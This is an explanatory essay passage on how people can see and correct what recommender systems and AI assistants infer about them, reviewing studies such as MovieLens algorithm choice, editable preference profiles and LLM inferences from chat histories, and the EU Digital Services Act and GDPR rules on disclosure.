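It matters which of these she can change. If she corrects only the inferred preference, the feed will apply the same rule to the next 40 videos and infer the same preference again. If she corrects the rule but the feed is still designed to lengthen visits, it may accurately record her love of poetry and play cat videos anyway, because they keep her there longer.

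### From readable profiles to a choice of algorithm

Researchers call a user model scrutable if the person it describes can read, question and correct it. In 1994, Cook and Kay presented "a viewable, explained user model", which Lyngs and colleagues count among the pioneering attempts to let people inspect and adjust a system's model of them. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) specifies that a user model is explicit. Many recommenders instead store a person's taste as a long list of unlabelled numbers, which would explain nothing to her if she saw it.

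Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, in *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, gave people control over the rule instead. From November 2014 to March 2015, they studied 3,005 existing users of MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. The site randomly assigned each user an algorithm, told them briefly that others were available, and let them switch from a menu at the top of the page. Each algorithm had a code name from role-playing games. The Peasant used average ratings, the Bard used film groups the user had picked, the Warrior recommended films similar to those the user had rated highly, and the Wizard used hidden patterns in everyone's ratings.

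About a quarter of users (748, or 24.9%) switched at least once, and 539 of them settled on a different algorithm from the one they started with. They typically made three changes, enough to try the main options and return to a favourite. The Wizard was the most common final choice, with the Warrior close behind. Among people who switched, the starting algorithm had no detectable effect on the final choice, though people who started with the Peasant were the most likely to switch.

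A quarter of users switched algorithms, which is high for an optional setting, but these were committed users whose accounts were typically over four years old. The menu gave them very little information about the assumptions they were choosing between, and described both the Warrior and the Wizard as "based on ratings". They could still change the rule without understanding it, by looking at the films it produced. Ekstrand and colleagues also found that measurable differences between the lists didn't directly predict which algorithm a user would choose, which is a good reason to let people try them.

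Lyngs and colleagues cite this experiment as a forerunner of their own proposal, in which users would choose between the fictional executives' metrics. They can imagine people expecting a right to choose the normative assumptions in their recommender systems. Users would then choose the system's aim as well as its rule, but aims would be harder to choose by trial and error. A film fan can compare two lists in a minute, whereas someone comparing a feed that minimises regret with one that maximises engagement may not know for weeks what they regret.

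### Agreeing to the aim first

Hofkirchner, Tscheligi and colleagues (in the 2007 journal issue edited by Phillips and Wiegerling) suggest asking people about the aim before a system tries to change their behaviour. They draw on a psychological theory that distinguishes two routes to persuasion, arguments and cues. Arguments can change attitudes for a long time, but only if people have the time and motivation to think. Cues, such as a well-timed picture, work on busy people, but their effects fade sooner and they can bypass people's judgement.

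In their design, the system first gives the user arguments for a goal at a quiet moment. It starts giving her cues during the day only if she agrees that the goal is worthwhile. In their example, perFrames, an office worker reads about the dangers of bad posture and how to sit properly. If she decides to change her habits, a display on her desk starts giving her cues about her posture.

One decision covers hundreds of later cues, so the help still takes her almost no effort. But she can only accept or refuse the goal, and the system's maker writes the arguments for it. Her agreement also leaves questions open, such as how often the display may distract her and what should happen if she has lost interest by March. In 2007, Hofkirchner and colleagues doubted that a computer could argue with a user as another person could. Language models now can. This makes the first conversation more informative,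 but it also gives companies a better way to talk people into goals that suit the company.

### Profiles in plain language

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the unlabelled numbers with a short description that the user can edit. In its invented example, a user has given low ratings to *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. The system infers that he dislikes romantic comedies, films about the Second World War and complicated films. He edits the description to say that he dislikes drunken antics, enjoys "more refined romantic comedies", and avoids violence unless the cinematography is great. He adds that he likes Pixar films but has seen them all. The system then recommends *Roman Holiday* instead of *The Waterboy*.

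Radlinski and colleagues want the system to base its recommendations on this text alone. Otherwise, the text might be a plausible story written after the fact, and editing it might change nothing. Their approach would also let people describe what they want in future, even if it differs from what they did in the past, so the poetry reader could write that she wants more poetry. The main difficulty is that a longer profile captures more of a person's taste but takes more effort to check. They think people will bother only if the effort is minimal and the recommendations soon improve.

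A readable profile doesn't show how the system will apply it. In Cahyono's experiment, the stored line "Prefers short, simple answers" led assistants to leave out safety warnings. A user who found that line in her profile would probably approve it because it is true, but she couldn't know how it had affected the answer about her generator.

### How *From Weights to Words* finds and edits preferences

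Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, developed a way to name the numbers inside a preference model and tested whether it helps. Any two options differ in thousands of ways. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, people assume she likes small classes, not that she prefers names near the start of the alphabet. A standard preference model has no such common sense. Language models have some, because they can explain a choice sensibly in words, and the method uses those explanations to decide which differences matter.

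It works in five steps:

1. Draw 100 pairs of options from a collection, such as films, including both similar and very different pairs.
2. Ask a language model for five reasons to choose each option in a pair.
3. Have it condense the reasons into a short list of dimensions, each with a name and a description of both extremes. For films, one runs from "Emotionally Neutral" to "Highly Emotional".
4. Have it compare pairs of options on each dimension, then use a Bradley-Terry model to turn the comparisons into a score for every option.
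5. Find the direction that best predicts those scores among the 4,096 numbers that represent each option inside the computer.

The films and the moral dilemmas each had ten dimensions. The film dimensions included action, humour, suspense and historical authenticity, and the dilemma dimensions included moral integrity, privacy and respect for tradition. The program infers someone's preferences only from how the options she chose differ along these dimensions from the ones she rejected.

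After each choice, the program can also show her what it has inferred. It picks the three dimensions on which the two options differ most and writes a sentence about each, such as "You aren't into action intensity". The researchers tested two ways of editing these sentences. In one, people kept or removed each sentence. In the other, they could change the stated preference to any of five levels, which for films were "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love".

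The program averages her edits into a second estimate of her preferences, θ̄, and then looks for the weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

misfit to her choices + (λ ÷ 2) × |θ|² + (μ ÷ 2) × |θ − θ̄|²

The term with λ stops the weights from growing too large on little evidence. The term with μ pulls them towards her edits. The result is roughly a weighted average of what her choices and her edits suggest. Suppose her choices suggest a weight of 2 for action and her edits suggest 0. If the evidence from her choices has a strength of 1 and we ignore λ, the final weight is about 0.7 when μ is 2 and about 1.8 when μ is 0.1. When μ is that small, telling the program that she doesn't care about action barely changes the weight.

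### The two experiments

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran one experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 people and another on films with 449, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant made 20 choices. In the first experiment, they picked the more ethical or understandable action, and in the second, the film they would rather watch right now. A third of the participants edited nothing, a third could keep or remove sentences, and a third could choose among the five levels.

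To measure accuracy, the researchers repeatedly fitted the model to all but one of a person's choices and checked whether it predicted the one left out. They compared the ten named dimensions with ten random ones. For people who made edits, they also compared a model that used the edits with one that ignored them but used the same choices and named dimensions. These participants saw both versions of their profile and rated which they preferred. Scores above 0 favoured the version with edits.

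| Measure | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gained from named rather than random dimensions | 8.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Accuracy gained from keeping or removing sentences | 4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Accuracy gained from choosing among five levels | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Preference for profile with sentences kept or removed | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Preference for profile with five levels | +0.64 | +1.37 |

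All these results were statistically significant except the −0.7.

Random dimensions are a weak baseline, so the researchers also compared the named dimensions with the ten unnamed dimensions that capture the most variation between options. The named ones predicted choices at least as well, so making the model readable didn't make it less accurate. But the named dimensions account for only about 15% of the variation between options in each experiment. Someone who picks films for a favourite actor, or because her sister recommended them, would find no sentence about that reason to edit.

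Edits helped most when the program had seen only a few choices. As choices accumulated, the models with and without edits converged. Editing therefore seems most useful when a person first starts using a system, before it has much evidence about her or has given her much reason to trust it.

### Approval is not proof of accuracy

When people kept or removed sentences about films, the model didn't predict their choices any better, yet they clearly preferred the resulting profile. The mismatch is wider than it appears in the table, because the researchers calculated those accuracy figures after the study, using settings that had worked best for other participants. The profiles people saw during the study used settings fixed beforehand, and with those, the film edits added only 0.1 and 0.5 points of accuracy, neither significant. Participants preferred these film profiles by the widest margins.

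People had reasons other than accuracy to like the profiles. They had just removed the sentences they disagreed with, so the result was bound to look more familiar. It may also have been more flattering, or they may have enjoyed having a say. A company that asks "Does this describe you?" and reports that most users said yes has therefore shown only that users find its profiles agreeable. It could learn more by showing some users a profile edited by someone else with similar tastes. If they approve of that one just as often, their approval is weak evidence that a profile is accurate.

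However, accuracy here means predicting choices, and choices are an imperfect guide to what people want. If the poetry reader moves "poetry" up to "love" and then keeps watching cat videos, her edit will make the model's predictions worse, but it may still be the best evidence the model has about which desire she wants it to serve. The film study can't distinguish such an edit from a user's mistake about her own tastes, because participants reported only what they would rather watch right now.

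Designers face this problem when they set μ, which determines how much users' edits count relative to their behaviour. For the dilemmas, the settings that best predicted people's choices nearly always gave the edits less weight than the settings people had used live. An engineer who tunes a system to predict behaviour may therefore reduce the influence of users' own corrections, and users couldn't tell this from their profiles. *From Weights to Words* lets people see and change the inferred preferences, but the designer still sets μ.

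### Seeing inferences from one's own conversations

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to inferences more personal than film preferences. They built a tool that reads a user's exported ChatGPT history and uses a language model to infer things the user never stated about their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. For example, if a user asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, the tool might infer that they feel pressured to work while ill. The tool links each inference to the messages it was based on.

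Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They were more curious than upset, with an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. One participant compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected, so much of the discomfort came from not realising that a system could infer such things.

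Both wrong inferences (22) and correct ones (15) also made participants uncomfortable. In one wrong inference, the tool mistook a detail in a job advert that a participant had pasted in for a fact about the participant. In another, it treated a single request as a lasting habit. One of the correct inferences was about legal records and touched on a participant's gender identity. Participants wanted to correct the wrong inferences. Some accepted the correct ones but wanted to restrict who could use them. Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using inferences to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), much less comfortable with advertisers using them (2.58), and least comfortable with use by outside tools that act on a user's behalf (2.34).

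A settings page with only a delete button serves these people badly. Someone who deletes a true inference about her health to keep it from advertisers also loses it when she asks for medical advice. Monteiro and colleagues recommend separate options to correct an inference, restrict its use or let it expire. They also found that people relied on the linked messages to decide what to do. The person who had pasted in the job advert could see that the tool had treated it as a self-description, a fault in the rule that would produce more errors later.

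The 77% covers a selected set of inferences. Participants picked half of them because they stood out, and the tool chose the rest because it rated them the most sensitive. Participants also judged accuracy themselves, and in the film study that kind of approval did not match predictive accuracy. They may have rejected some inferences that were true, or accepted some because they sounded plausible. The figure is also not an error rate for ChatGPT, whose own user model may be quite different.

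Monteiro and colleagues do not resolve the trade-off between reviewing each new inference and setting standing rules. Reviewing each inference lets people take its context into account, but it quickly becomes a chore. A standing rule such as "never use anything about my family" is less work, but it would also block that information when a user wants help with their family.

### Choosing how much a system asks

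Letting people decide how often a system consults them can limit the chore. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Elicitive User Interfaces* with Ditto, a program that builds a small app on request, such as a travel planner, and marks where it had to guess what the user wanted. A mark might be a question, an empty slot or a set of alternative layouts.

Twelve people saw 330 marks and responded to 42% of them. In 63% of the cases they rated, they said they hadn't had the preference in mind until they saw the mark. They rated the marks they ignored about as welcome as those they responded to (3.97 and 3.98 out of 5), sometimes because a mark confirmed that they liked what they already had. A system that learned only from responses would wrongly treat the ignored marks as unwanted.

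Three of the participants then used Ditto for their own projects over three or four days. The program built a profile of how each person liked to be consulted, on six scales that included how noticeable the marks were, how often they appeared and how strongly they pushed the user to answer. In a closing interview, the researchers showed them these scales as sliders. All three preferred the sliders to a checklist of individual kinds of mark, which one called "extra effort". They wanted a single profile for all their tasks, with small adjustments for particular ones.

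That idea is promising but has very little evidence behind it. Three volunteers had already chosen to come back, and the study didn't include a version of Ditto that never asked questions. With a slider, users also have to describe themselves in general terms, and in Lai and colleagues' email study, people's general views about when they wanted help predicted their choices poorly. A sensible design would start from the slider setting and adjust it based on how people react to actual questions.

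*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that watches the screen, listens to speech and follows mouse activity while someone explores a public database. It can stay silent, ask whether the user wants help, or help directly. Users control what it may perceive separately from how far it may step in, two settings that products often combine. They can also read an audit that explains its interventions and some of its decisions to stay silent.

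In sessions with 16 people, some left every source of information switched on but limited SpotMe to asking or staying silent. With a single slider for "how proactive", they would have had to give up information sources to restrict SpotMe's actions. A silent assistant otherwise looks much like one that has lost track, and the audit helped them interpret the silence as a decision they could disagree with.

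Seeing the evidence also led some participants to click, highlight and speak in ways that SpotMe could interpret more easily. Søraker and Brey had predicted this kind of adaptation. The sessions were short and staged, with participants thinking aloud, so they don't show whether anyone would keep this up at home.

### Does manual control defeat the purpose?

These designs ask different things of the user:

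| Design | What users see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and Kay's user model | Inferred profile, with explanations | The profile |
| Ekstrand and colleagues' menu | Short descriptions of algorithms | The rule |
| Lyngs and colleagues' proposal | A choice of metrics | The rule and the aim |
| Hofkirchner and colleagues' two stages | The aim and arguments for it | Whether to accept the aim |
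| Radlinski and colleagues' profiles | Inferred preferences in prose | Any of the text |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues' sentences | Inferred preferences after each choice | Whether each applies, or how strongly |
| Monteiro and colleagues' tool | Inferences and the messages behind them | Nothing yet, though users described the controls they wanted |
| Kim and colleagues' sliders | How the system asks | How the system asks |
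| Khan and colleagues' settings and audit | Evidence and reasons for acting or staying silent | What it perceives and how far it steps in |

Only Lyngs and colleagues and Hofkirchner and colleagues let people choose or refuse the aim, and neither paper reports a test with users.

Søraker and Brey doubt that manual controls solve much. A device that infers desires is meant to spare people the work of giving instructions, so needing constant adjustment defeats that purpose. They point out that many people can't or won't configure a video recorder, and will go along with whatever the device requires of them. On a shared device, those who know how to configure it will have more influence than everyone else.

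The evidence on effort partly supports them. Most MovieLens users never used the menu. But people in the Compass study changed their preferences far more often with controls inside the feed than with controls on a separate page. The controls were equally manual in both versions, so people's willingness to use a control evidently depends a great deal on where and when it appears. People answered many of Ditto's marks for the same reason, since each mark was next to the thing it would change.

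Help can also fall between effortless and manual, a possibility the objection leaves out. Correcting a profile once can prevent the same mistake many times, and agreeing to a goal in advance covers every later cue. If the poetry reader spends one minute explaining what she wants, and this saves her two minutes of scrolling past cats every week, she has saved time overall within a week. The effort is wasted only if the correction has little effect or she has to keep repeating it, and both depend on the designer's choices, such as the value of μ.

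Their worry about skilled users is harder to answer, because researchers have mostly studied skilled users. Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5. Eight of Kim and colleagues' twelve participants had formal training in design or front-end development. On MovieLens, people who switched algorithms were more likely to sign in again at least a week later (83% compared with 55%), which suggests that the menu attracted the keenest users. Wojtowicz and colleagues recruited a much larger group online, but they told people to make edits, so their results don't show who would make them unprompted.

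Language models reduce the skill users need to correct a feed's assumptions. Someone who would never find the right menu can say "stop showing me cats". But she must first realise that the feed has made an assumption she could change, and the people who know least about these systems are the least likely to realise this. A company can make feedback less skewed towards knowledgeable users by asking a random sample of users, as Facebook does for its videos, instead of relying on those who volunteer corrections.

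Shared devices add a problem that skill doesn't solve. A daughter who understands the thermostat's settings page can change the household's profile to suit herself, and the page will then show everyone an assumption that only she approved. Storing each person's preference separately, as An and colleagues suggest, would at least let her mother see that the thermostat has no record of her own preference.

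### What European law requires companies to disclose

Most people will see only what companies choose or have to show them. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, covers online platforms such as social networks and video sites, which store users' content and share it with the public. Small companies are generally exempt. A platform's terms and conditions must explain in plain language the main parameters of its recommender systems, including the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and any options users have to change the parameters. If a platform offers several ways to rank content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control directly accessible from the ranked content. The Compass results suggest that this last requirement matters a good deal.

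Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting her interests. A chronological feed is a common way to comply.

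Under the Act, users therefore mainly see the rule, and only in a general form that is the same for everyone. A platform can comply by explaining that it weights finished videos heavily, without telling any user what it has inferred about her. Article 38 lets her avoid profiling but not correct it. That may be a poor option for many people, since the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones. A thermostat or a private assistant isn't normally an online platform, so these articles don't cover it.

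The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies much more widely. Under Article 15, a person can ask a company for a copy of her personal data and an explanation of why it uses them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, says this right covers inferred data, including the results of personalisation. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected. This is straightforward for a wrong address but harder for an inferred preference, such as a liking for cat videos, because she and the company may both have evidence. The company's evidence is likely to be her viewing history, which might show that she finished 40 cat videos.

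The GDPR does less to expose the rule. Companies must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" at least when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing credit. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that ran an automated credit check had to explain, in understandable terms, which personal data it had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Few people could show that a video recommendation affects them as seriously as a refusal of credit.

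In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The package would not change Articles 27 or 38 of the Digital Services Act.

Both laws let the company choose what its feed is meant to achieve. The company must state its purposes, but a phrase such as "to personalise your feed" could describe either helping a woman read more poetry or keeping her watching cat videos. She can object to some uses of her data and, on the largest platforms, switch to a feed without profiling, but she has no right to a feed that uses her profile to pursue an aim she chooses.
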